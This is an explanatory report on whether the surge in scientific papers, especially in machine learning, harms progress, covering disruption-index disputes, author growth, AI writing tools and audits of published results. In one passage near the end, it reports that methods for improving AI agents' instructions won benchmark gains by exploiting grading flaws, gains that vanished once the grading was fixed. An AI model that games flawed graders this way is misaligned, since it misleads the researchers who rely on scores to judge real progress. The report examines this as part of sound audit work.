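| Share with a score above 0 | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share scoring in the top 5% of all papers | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number scoring in the top 5% | 88 | 360 | 600 |

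The share of highly disruptive papers falls sharply as fields grow, but their number rises. A field a hundred times larger has about seven times as many. At face value, these figures show steeply diminishing returns rather than harm, since harm would require the number in the last row to fall. The figures look worse for large fields if crowding is the cause, because ten separate fields of 10,000 papers would produce 3,600 highly disruptive papers, against 600 for one field of 100,000.

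The index can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with new ideas. Suppose reference lists get longer, and three of the ten authors who cited the example paper alone now also cite one of its sources. F drops to 7, B rises to 7 and the score goes from 0.3 to 0, though nobody's opinion of the paper has changed. Or suppose the paper's sources are popular in a crowded field, so that R is 606 instead of 6. The score is then about 0.01, below the cutoff of 0.0256 that Chu and Evans used for highly disruptive work. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that this kind of growth, which they call citation inflation, pushes scores down over time. They estimate that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Chu and Evans's disruption results are therefore weaker than their results on how citations concentrate.

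The disruption index became famous in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in *Nature* that science and technology were becoming less disruptive. According to Curry and Waltman's *Disruption eruption* (2026), the reported average scores fell by around 90%, to near zero. The finding came up in Congressional hearings and White House speeches.

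Park, Leahey and Funk also found that the number of highly disruptive papers had barely changed, which is more relevant to the question of volume than the falling average. In a 2025 analysis of 41 million papers, Li and colleagues likewise found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed stable for six decades, even though the share of papers with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. If the index can be trusted, the enormous growth in papers had almost no effect on the number of highly disruptive ones.

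### The dispute over missing references

If a paper has no references, no later paper can cite them, so B and R are both zero and the index equals 1, its maximum, as soon as one later paper cites it. A paper whose references are missing from the database is therefore scored as a perfect breakthrough.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that the 2023 analysis included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. A bug in charting software had dropped them from the published histograms, but they remained in the averages. Without them, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially. Holst and colleagues then randomly sampled 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. They checked the original documents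 and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Records with missing references make up a shrinking share of the data over time, so on this account the average fell mostly because the data improved.

They also added one variable to Park's regression, which marks entries with no recorded references. For papers, they used the open database SciSciNet because Web of Science is closed. With the added variable, the fall in papers' scores between 1944 and 2011 shrank from 0.16 to 0.04, and the fall in patents' scores between 1980 and 2010 shrank from 0.37 to 0.16.

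Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of the works they could match in the critics' sample weren't research. The sample contained at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and similar items, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides and some children's books, none of which would cite anything. This material fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which alone would produce a falling share of entries without references. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had recorded the references correctly for 45.

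Park and colleagues then ran the critics' regression on their own data. Papers' scores still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). Patents' scores fell by 0.155.

For patents, the two teams got nearly the same number but described it differently. For papers, their estimates differ by a factor of two, and the choice of database probably explains much of that. Park and colleagues stress that every decline is statistically significant, but almost any difference would be with tens of millions of papers, so the size of the decline matters more. A fall of 0.082 is large on a scale where the average paper scores 0.040, and a fall of 0.04 is not negligible either. The original 90% figure is hard to defend as a measure of how much science has changed.

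*Nature* published the critique and the reply together in August 2026, three years after the original paper. By then the critics had softened their title to say that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. VUB (2026), the Brussels university where Holst works, quotes Vincent Ginis, who led the critique, as saying that the correction doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking either. INSEAD, Park's business school, quotes Funk as saying that the finding "holds every time". Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because the Web of Science licence prevents Park and colleagues from sharing the records.

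Other evidence favours some real decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of trends in disruptiveness, most of which report a fall. Some of the studies don't use citations, including one based on the text of US patents. It estimates that average disruptive potential in 2010 was about a quarter of its peak, a fall that missing references can't explain. But the five people who compiled the list include Park, Leahey and Funk, and the group found the studies by searching for work that cites four papers on the index. Many of the 105 studies also analyse the same few databases, so they amount to far fewer than 105 independent tests.

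Even if the decline is real, its cause is still uncertain. The studies on the list propose several explanations, including larger teams, an ageing workforce and the growing amount that a newcomer must learn. Most of these would apply no matter how many papers were published.

Some critics object to the disruption index itself. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) wrote *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* in response to a paper in *Science* that used the index to argue that older academics do less disruptive work, and linked this to the end of mandatory retirement. Leibel and Bornmann, who reviewed the literature on the index, want more research on whether its scores are valid before anyone uses them to evaluate research.

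### Computer science by itself

Holst and colleagues repeated their analysis on 1.68 million computer-science papers from 1970 to 2010. About one in nine had a perfect disruption score, and 85% of those had no recorded references. When they excluded the papers with perfect scores, the decline in disruption disappeared. This is the most direct check on computer science alone, and it does not support the idea that the field became less disruptive as it grew, though the data end before deep learning became dominant.

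Several of the studies that Wu and colleagues list cover later years, and their results differ. Tang and colleagues, using 646,100 papers on AI from 1950 to 2019, found that disruptiveness fell steadily until 2014 and then rose sharply as the field turned to deep learning. A second study, of 665,000 papers by AI researchers up to 2023, measured disruptiveness from the text instead of citations and found a decline. Cao and Cai also found a decline in nearly every category of AI patents over the past two decades. In human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, Chen and Li found that disruptive work had grown more slowly than the number of papers.

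The upturn after 2014 counts against the view that crowding stifles new ideas, because conferences such as ICLR were growing rapidly in those years. A powerful new method seems able to outweigh any effect of crowding, at least for a while. The result is somewhat uncertain because papers from the end of the sample had little time to collect citations.

These tools also suit machine learning poorly. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, notes that most such research uses journals and timescales of decades. Preprints spread machine-learning ideas within months, and rejected papers often stay in circulation. The study also lists known faults of the index, including that its scores are unreliable where citations are sparse and that it misses influence that passes through several generations of papers. A five-year window is long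 for a field whose results go out of date so quickly.

### Counting ideas and counting effort

Researchers can avoid citations by looking at what papers are about. In *Quantifying the cognitive extent of science* (2015), the information scientist Staša Milojević used the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, and counted the distinct phrases in a fixed number of titles from each period. Equal samples are needed because a larger set of titles contains more distinct phrases, but each new title adds fewer of them. A simple total would therefore rise with volume and then flatten even if authors were as inventive as ever. With equal samples, a higher count means that the same number of papers covers a wider range of topics.

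The count did not necessarily grow in the same periods as publication. Milojević also found that papers by large teams covered less ground than the same number of papers by small teams. A 2018 review in *Science* by Santo Fortunato and colleagues drew on this work for the often-repeated claim that the number of papers grows exponentially while the space of ideas grows only linearly.

If that is right, it is clear evidence of diminishing returns but not of harm, because the space of ideas is still expanding. Phrases in titles are also only a rough measure of ideas. Authors can give an old idea a new name, which would be a serious problem for this measure in machine learning, where people name almost every method they publish. The count would also miss a real advance published under a familiar title.

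Economists have measured progress by its results instead of by citations. In their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers needed to achieve it. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher salaries don't count as more research effort.

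Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but the research effort behind that rate grew 18-fold after the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much to it. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years.

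This is probably the best evidence that research in general has diminishing returns, because it uses results that people outside science care about. But we can learn little from it about papers, because the figures would be the same if chip companies had published nothing. The chip example also shows how a field can progress without slowing while getting much less from each researcher, provided that the number of researchers keeps rising.

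Nobody has settled why productivity fell. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, writes that the White House science office appears to blame funding agencies and universities, while many economists think that discoveries get harder as the easier ones run out. If the economists are right, publishing fewer papers would not bring the easy discoveries back.

### Do prolific researchers write more of the best papers?

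The equal-odds rule implies that hits rise in proportion to output. Two large studies tested this, and the results of both favoured prolific authors.

In *Quantity and/or Quality?* (2016), Ulf Sandström and Peter van den Besselaar counted the papers that about 48,000 researchers in Sweden published between 2008 and 2011, and the citations those papers had received by 2014. Researchers who published more also had more papers among the most cited. On the whole, the number of highly cited papers did not level off as output rose, which it should have done if the most productive researchers mainly wrote papers that nobody needs.

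Vincent Larivière and Rodrigo Costas published *How Many Is Too Many?* the same year, using data on 28 million researchers from 1980 to 2013. They applied a stricter test by measuring the share of each person's papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. Under the equal-odds rule, this share should stay the same however much a person publishes, but on average it rose with the number of papers. For example, if someone with 10 papers has a 1% chance of a top-1% paper each time and someone with 100 papers has a 2% chance, the second person can expect 20 times as many top-1% papers from 10 times as many papers.

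The pattern was strongest for researchers who started their careers early in the period, while more recent cohorts showed decreasing returns. Larivière and Costas concluded that publishing as much as possible had not lowered the share of highly cited papers for established researchers, but that this did not always hold for younger ones. That is worrying for machine learning, where so many authors are new. The difference could mean that pressure to publish has changed what young researchers do, or it could reflect how little time they had had to gather citations and build a reputation.

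Neither study shows that a given researcher would get more hits by writing more. Productive people may be more talented, or have better students and more money. The head of a large laboratory is an author on most of what it publishes. An early hit also brings grants that fund more papers, so hits may cause higher output. Readers are also more likely to notice work by researchers whose names they know.

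Comparing a researcher's busy years with the same person's quieter ones avoids some of these problems. Li and colleagues did this in *Productive scientists are associated with lower disruption in scientific publishing* (*PNAS*, 2024). More productive scientists received more citations per paper, in line with the two earlier studies, but their papers scored lower on the disruption index. A scientist's scores also tended to be lower in the years they published most. Perhaps people in a hurry choose safer projects. The evidence depends on the disputed index, though comparing people with themselves removes some of its distortions.

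These results also have a more basic limit as evidence about a whole field. Because the top 1% is a rank, the number of papers in it would double if every researcher doubled their output, even if the field learned nothing new. An author who publishes more can gain a larger share of a fixed amount of attention, at the expense of others. So Sandström, van den Besselaar, Larivière and Costas give good evidence that writing more benefits the individual, and against the idea that prolific authors mostly publish junk, but much less evidence that a field gains when everyone writes more.

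### Attention, truth and use

A citation shows that an author knew of a paper and thought it worth mentioning, or wanted to give that impression. Citations are therefore a fair measure of attention, and Chu and Evans's best-supported claim is that attention concentrates on a few papers as fields grow. Citations can't show whether this concentration harms a field.

People can also fake citations. In 2024, to show how easy this is, a researcher gave his cat a Google Scholar profile and got it an h-index of 11, meaning 11 papers with at least 11 citations each (Woelert, 2026, *Why Citations Are Moribund*).

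In a 2021 study, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared papers in psychology, economics and general science journals that other teams had tried to replicate, and found that those that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded. The gap remained after the failures became public, and only about 12% of later citations to those papers mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to more interesting results.

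Funk, whose index started much of this dispute, calls citations a useful proxy but "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure" in an interview quoted in *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026). In the same piece, Larivière advises running away from single numbers.

Use is just as hard to measure from citations. An engineer who downloads a model, builds a product on it and never writes a paper leaves no citation, and neither does a researcher who tries a published method and finds that it doesn't work.

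## Counts of who is writing the extra papers

The number of papers can grow because more people write them or because each person writes more. A limit on submissions per author addresses only the second cause.

### Splitting growth into authors and output

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, measured both parts for computer science between 2010 and 2025. They used arXiv preprints, ICLR submissions and DBLP, a database of published computer-science articles and conference papers. Their method relies on fractional counting, which divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors. Every paper gives out exactly one credit, so the credits must add up to the number of papers:

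papers = number of authors × average credits per author

Suppose Ana writes one paper alone and another with Ben. Ana has 1.5 credits and Ben has 0.5, so the average is 1 credit per author, and two authors times 1 gives two papers. If four authors write five papers the next year, the average is 1.25. The number of papers has grown 2.5-fold, the number of authors has doubled and the average has grown 1.25-fold. Li and colleagues take logarithms, which turn this multiplication into a sum. In this example, the extra authors account for 76% of the growth and higher output per author for 24%.

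Growth in the number of authors accounts for nearly all, or more than all, of the growth in papers. Submissions to ICLR grew 23.9-fold between the 2017 and 2025 meetings, while the number of people submitting grew 25-fold. Extra authors account for 101.4% of that growth, which exceeds 100% because average credit per author (submissions divided by authors) fell slightly. The share is 98.9% for computer science on arXiv from 2022 to 2025, after the release of ChatGPT. For publications in DBLP between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023, it is 134% because average credit fell substantially.

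This calculation is only accounting, so it can't explain why there are more authors. If every paper added a co-author who appeared on no other paper, the number of authors would rise and the average number of papers per author would fall, though nobody had done any more research. Author lists have grown, from an average of 2.64 names per arXiv computer-science paper in 2010–2012 to 4.75 in 2023–2025. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation, crediting each paper only to its first-listed author, who usually did most of the work. New first authors still account for 91% of the growth from 2022 to 2025, and higher output per first author for 9%.

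The result shows only that the average author was not writing much more. AI tools could still be a cause of the growth, because a tool that helps someone write a first paper adds an author without raising output per author.

### Newcomers and the people who stayed

The average stayed flat, but the people posting changed a lot. The number of people posting computer-science papers on arXiv nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, from about 156,000 to 309,000, and more than half of those who posted in 2021 posted nothing in 2025. The last column of this table is Li and colleagues' author counts multiplied by their averages.

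| Authors on arXiv in computer science | Number | Average credits, 2021 | Average credits, 2025 | Change in papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | | 0.328 | +66,900 |
| Returning after an absence in 2021 | 36,574 | | 0.493 | +18,000 |
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 | +19,700 |
| Active in 2021 only | 87,539 | 0.342 | | −29,900 |

People active in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%. If they had kept to their 2021 rate, arXiv would have received about 13% fewer computer-science papers in 2025. The overall average stayed flat because there were so many newcomers, who wrote about a third as much. The claim that "nearly all growth comes from new authors" is therefore true of the average but leaves out the increase in established researchers' output.

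Some of that increase is probably ordinary career progress. Someone who was a first-year doctoral student in 2021 may be running a small group by 2025, and people who do badly tend to leave the field, which removes them from the comparison. The same calculation for 2017 to 2021 would show whether 41% is unusual.

Li and colleagues also sorted authors into twenty groups by their output in 2018–2020 and followed those who published in both 2021 and 2025. Output became more unequal within every group. Among the top 5% by first-author papers, the average rose by about a third while the median stayed at two papers a year. In the equivalent group under fractional counting, 56% raised their output and 43% reduced it. Li and colleagues mention unequal access to AI tools and unequal skill in using them as possible reasons, but have no data on either.

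About three-quarters of the people who posted their first computer-science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. The number of computer-science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold from 2010 to 2023, while the number of formal publications in DBLP only doubled, so a large part of arXiv's growth comes from researchers starting to post preprints. That doesn't explain ICLR's growth, since every submission there is a request for review.

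### The same pattern over a century

Studies from before the boom found much the same thing. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) reports that publications in the field grew by 9.3% a year, while the average author's number of papers grew by less than 2% when each coauthored paper counted in full. When credit for a paper was divided among its coauthors, even the most prolific authors' output declined.

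Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, looked at all the sciences. The main difficulty in such work is that a database can't easily tell one J. Smith from another, so they limited their sample to people with at least three initials, such as Vleminckx-SGE, who rarely share a name with anyone. They counted the papers that each of 41,427 researchers, who began publishing between 1900 and 1998, produced in the first 15 years of their career.

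Researchers published more papers in recent decades, but their number of co-authors grew faster. When Fanelli and Larivière divided the papers by the number of co-authors, or counted only first-author papers, the increase disappeared. People who started publishing in 1998 had on average two fewer first-author papers after 15 years than people who started in 1950. Fanelli and Larivière conclude that the common belief that pressure to publish has flooded the literature with sliced-up, trivial or false results is probably wrong or at least exaggerated.

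That conclusion goes further than the counts support, because a researcher could publish at a steady rate and still put less into each paper. The sample also leaves out anyone who stopped publishing within 15 years or worked outside North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. In Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Italy, first-author output tripled after 1980, so the flat average does not hold everywhere. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a long-run rise in individual output explains the growth of science before 2013, when its data end.

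### Prolific authors

An average can also hide a small group of very prolific authors. In 2025, 2,512 people earned more than four fractional credits each in arXiv computer science. They were 0.8% of authors and held about 11% of the credit. Li and colleagues' figures imply that people above this threshold earned about 5,500 credits in 2021 and 17,400 in 2025. That increase is about a sixth of the field's net growth over those years.

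*Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) covers 87,137 papers published at 11 conferences from 2014 to 2023. It counts an author as prolific if they had at least five papers at one conference in one year. At CVPR in 2023, prolific authors were 1% of all authors and appeared on more than half of the papers. One person published over 80 papers at the 11 conferences that year.

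Azad and Banu's figure is so much larger mainly because they give every author full credit for each paper. Suppose a professor has ten students, and each writes one paper with the professor as the only co-author. The professor is one of 11 authors and appears on all ten papers. Fractional counting gives the professor five papers, and first-author counting gives none. Each of these counts is fair, but the ten papers exist because ten students wrote them. If the professor retired and the students found other supervisors, most of the papers would probably still appear.

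Some papers by prolific authors may add little. *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?* (Grove, 2026) describes a preprint which found that the number of scientists across all fields who published at least 40 papers in a year rose by 66% between 2019 and 2023, while total publications grew by 15%. Grove also reports that Giovanni Abramo and Ciriaco Andrea D'Angelo found that highly prolific authors in several disciplines wrote higher-impact papers on average than comparable colleagues. Larivière and Costas found a similar pattern across the sciences. Abramo suggests that large networks and good funding explain the advantage, and that some of these authors may receive credit for work they contributed little to.

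A limit aimed at prolific authors can therefore do little to slow the growth. Even if people above the four-credit line had added nothing since 2021, five-sixths of the growth on arXiv would remain. ICLR's chairs report that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to the 2026 meeting. A much lower limit, of four accepted papers, would have affected over half of CVPR's programme in 2023. But a laboratory could respond by taking the professor's name off some papers and submitting just as many.

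Azad and Banu see evidence for submission limits in IJCAI, an artificial-intelligence conference that allows eight submissions per author. Its number of accepted papers has levelled off while other conferences have grown. The evidence is weak, because organisers decide how many papers to accept. IJCAI's number of distinct authors has also levelled off, which a limit on papers per person wouldn't directly cause.

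If paper counts are growing because more people are writing papers, the pool of possible reviewers is growing too. Li and colleagues use this argument to support requiring authors to review. ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers for submissions from 76,159 authors, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), so most authors did not review. Many of the others may be too inexperienced to review well. At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee.

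### AI writing tools and individual output

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., *Science*, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how language models affect an individual researcher's output. It covers 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). To detect AI assistance, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and measured which words became more or less common. They counted later abstracts with the same pattern of words as AI-assisted. They took the month of an author's first AI-assisted paper as when the author adopted language models, and compared the author's output before and after that month with that of similar researchers who never adopted them.

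After researchers adopted the tools, their output was 36% higher on arXiv, 53% higher on bioRxiv and 60% higher on SSRN. The gain was smallest, about 24%, for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. For people with Asian names at institutions in Asia, it ranged from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv, which fits the idea that the tools help most with writing in a second language. The analysis excludes the core AI subfields to keep the boom in AI research from distorting the results, so it provides little evidence about machine learning.

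Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) object in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the method would find a gain even if AI had no effect. Suppose a detector flags 15% of papers at random. An author has a 15% chance of a flag in a month with one paper, and a 56% chance in a month with five. The month before an author's first flag contains no flagged paper by definition, and such months have fewer papers than average. The return to normal output afterwards then looks like a gain. If authors publish at random around a steady rate, the apparent gain is 1/(1 − p) − 1, where p is the share of papers flagged, or nearly 18% when p is 15%.

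Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv analysis and replaced the AI detector with meaningless ones. Their reconstruction gave an average gain of about 43%. Flagging any abstract that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45%, and random flags gave about 35%. Running the AI detector on abstracts from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, gave about 12%.

Kusumegi and colleagues accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), that the artefact is real, but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They say prolific authors are more likely both to use AI and to get a random flag, so the meaningless detectors partly pick out real adopters. They also tried methods that avoid the problem. One identified adopters from their 2023 papers and found that their output rose by 17% to 25% between early 2022 and early 2024,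 depending on how strict the detector was. Another compared adopters with people who had not adopted yet, which should understate the effect, and found a gain of about 7%. The same tests on data from before ChatGPT found no effect.

So the output of researchers who adopted the first widely used language models probably rose by between 7% and 25%, well below the original 36%. The tools may not have caused even this gain, because researchers who are about to have a productive year may be more inclined to try them. None of the new tests accounts for that, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge.

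Kusumegi and colleagues' evidence on quality is the reversal that Achim cites: more complex prose usually goes with a higher chance of publication, but in AI-assisted papers it goes with a lower one. They confirmed this in machine learning with reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. The reversal doesn't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

### Do AI users study fewer things?

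Researchers might also write more papers while covering less ground. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, using 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI in the research itself, from older statistical learning methods to neural networks and chatbots. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

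Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Hao and colleagues measured breadth with software that maps papers so that those on similar topics lie close together, then compared how wide an area samples of papers covered. AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller area than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues interpret this as crowding around popular problems that have plenty of data.

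Scientists who use AI differ from others in many ways, such as funding and group size, so the threefold difference does not estimate what AI would do for a given person. The difference remained after controlling for early-career position, but Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause. The difference in breadth is also small, and it compares AI papers with other papers. Slightly narrower AI papers could still widen a field if scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, so the result would count as harm only if scientists gave up that work to write them. Hao and colleagues exclude computer science and mathematics, so their study cannot show whether machine learning is narrowing.

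Kusumegi and colleagues found a sign of the opposite tendency in what scientists read. After adopting AI writing tools, authors cited books more often, and their other citations were slightly newer and slightly less famous. In late 2026, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* measured how the language of research papers had changed since chatbots appeared, including word variety and the density of technical terms, and concluded that the effect on science as a whole was still limited.

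### The jump of 2026

Li and colleagues' data end at the close of 2025, and Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024. Neither dataset covers the period in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, became able to do much of a research project.

*Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) uses monthly arXiv counts up to September 2026 and does not try to detect AI text. The number of papers without a computer-science label grew by about 8% a year from 2022, close to arXiv's historical rate, but from December 2025 it was 17% above that trend. The break followed the release of several capable agents in late 2025, and Contaldi found no comparable break after earlier models.

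The largest change was in mathematics, where submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, and distinct authors from 8,267 to 13,536. Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth to additional authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. Li and colleagues' measure, average credit, combines the last two, so by that measure higher output accounts for a third of the growth in mathematics, compared with 1% in computer science from 2022 to 2025. The true share in mathematics is probably larger, because a single-month count records part of the extra output as extra authors. Someone who goes from one paper a year to two is twice as likely to appear in any given September.

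The number of single-author papers rose by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed-matter physics over the first nine months of the year. It rose by 44% in quantitative biology, although the field's total number of papers fell. The share of solo papers did not shift in this way in experimental particle physics, where large collaborations report measurements. Contaldi thinks this pattern is what one would expect if AI agents can now complete desk-based research. But the data don't show which papers used agents, and mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular coding agent in early 2026, according to a survey. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) provides some direct support, reporting that the share of mathematics preprints whose authors disclosed substantive AI use rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in the first 20 days of August.

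An AI agent fetched the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft for Contaldi's own paper in about 3.75 hours. Contaldi intervened about 60 times and estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. If other papers are as easy to produce, a researcher could turn a career's worth of modest questions into papers in a year. Those papers might be good. Mathematicians have gained a great many new results from AI in 2026, and nobody has yet worked out how much the additional preprints contribute.

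AI research did not jump in the same way. Computer-science preprints were 5.5% above trend, and those in the categories for artificial intelligence and language processing were below it. Both categories had been growing by more than 40% a year, and such a steep trend may hide some effect of agents. Contaldi's count for the artificial-intelligence category, which includes papers also listed elsewhere, roughly doubled in two years, far less than the sixfold growth Avasthi reports. If ICLR 2027 did receive three times as many submissions as the year before, preprints did not rise to match. Authors may be sending conferences work that they would not post as preprints, or that they would once have kept to themselves.

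*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports results from software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. In a sample of 996 submissions to the conference's track for evaluations and datasets, the detector attributed at least 90% of the text to AI in 9.3% of papers, up from 0.8% a year earlier. In the track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, the share rose from 11.9% to 42.7%, although the 2026 rules banned AI-generated papers. The detector flagged none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, so false alarms are probably rare, but the figures depend on the settings. Checking the position papers in passages of about 100 words instead of 250 to 350 cut the share from 42.7% to 12.7%.

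Pangram, which makes a detector for AI-written text, found that AI had written more than half of the text in 9% of submissions to ICLR's 2026 meeting. Several hundred submissions were entirely AI-written, though the chairs had removed some before the count. A detector's result is based on wording, so it can't distinguish a careful study that an AI wrote up from one that an AI also designed and ran. Studies done entirely by AI can be very cheap. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an estimate of $15 a paper for The AI Scientist, a system that goes from an idea to a finished manuscript.

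None of this shows who wrote the additional machine-learning submissions of 2026. Contaldi broke down authorship only for fields outside computer science. ICML's 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors average about a third of a paper per author, and the same count for its 2025 meeting would show whether that average has risen.

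## Audits of published machine-learning papers

Author counts can identify who writes the extra papers, but finding out whether those papers add anything requires checking their claims. Most machine-learning papers report that a new method beats older ones on a standard test, so an auditor can rerun the comparison, giving every method the same data, computing time and amount of tuning. Tuning means trying out values for settings such as how fast a model learns.

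Authors have much more reason to tune their own method than to tune the methods they compare it with. Suppose a new method scores 82 after its authors try 200 settings, and they compare it with an older paper's score of 80, which came from trying ten. If the old method also reaches 82 after 200 tries, the new one has not improved the score. Scores also vary between training runs because training starts from random numbers, so a good audit repeats each run and checks whether the gap between methods is larger than this variation.

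### Old methods with fair tuning

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned several network designs with the same automated search. The oldest, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) from 1997, beat newer designs that had reportedly surpassed it. On a standard collection of newspaper text, their LSTM had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of about 58, compared with a published score of 64 for a newer network of similar size.

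In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple older methods, such as suggesting what similar customers liked, often beat six of the seven, and the last did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested methods for metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Earlier papers had often reported more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but the gains were marginal when the methods were compared under equal conditions.

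These audits are strong evidence that a subfield can publish for years without much progress, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because auditors tend to pick subfields where they already suspect a problem. A subfield can also recover quickly. Within about two years of the LSTM's win, the transformer, a different design, had overtaken it on most language tasks.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) re-tested methods that improve AI agents by rewriting their instructions over many rounds. It found that typical differences between these methods are too small for the usual evaluations to detect. For the largest reported gains, on twelve benchmarks, the auditors added only one sentence to the original instructions, the new rule that seemed most responsible for the gain. With some exceptions, that sentence reproduced the whole gain. The added sentences worked because of flaws in the grading,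 such as judging an answer by its wording instead of its meaning. When the auditors fixed the grading, the gains vanished.

Other audits examine a single paper. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) re-tested a method meant to make an image model detect glaucoma equally well in different groups of patients. With the official code, the method did worse on most measures than ordinary training without the fairness step, although the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) cites an award-winning ICML 2022 paper on protecting private data. Carlini and colleagues responded to that paper that its technique gave no better privacy than a naive alternative.

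Researchers publish few such re-tests. According to the ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026 accepted 16 papers, compared with 7,900 in the main track.

### AI agents as auditors

Re-running a paper's experiments used to take a person days or weeks, and AI agents can now do some of that work. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, tried this in summer 2026 with alphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints. Their call for participants, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), asked people to pick a paper, run a coding agent on it and publish a log of the results. In 19 days, 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers, about a third of those ICML accepted that year.

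In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that an automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and found 266 fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim appeared false or contested, but a low error rate among the agents could produce that figure. They extracted about 16 claims per paper, so if they wrongly disputed 1.6% of claims at random, 23% of papers would have at least one disputed claim. Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers.

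The project found real faults, including a flawed theorem about robustness, and several authors confirmed the problems and began correcting them. But some of the refutations were wrong. The organisers withdrew one because the agent had compared running times in different units. Many other checks were inconclusive because code or data was missing or the agent had tested only a small version of the experiment.

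In a stricter test, *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and fixed in advance one central result to reproduce from each, how closely it had to be matched, and a computing budget. Four AI models each tried every paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. Even for papers with publicly released code, data and trained models, the best of the four matched only 14 of 34 results.

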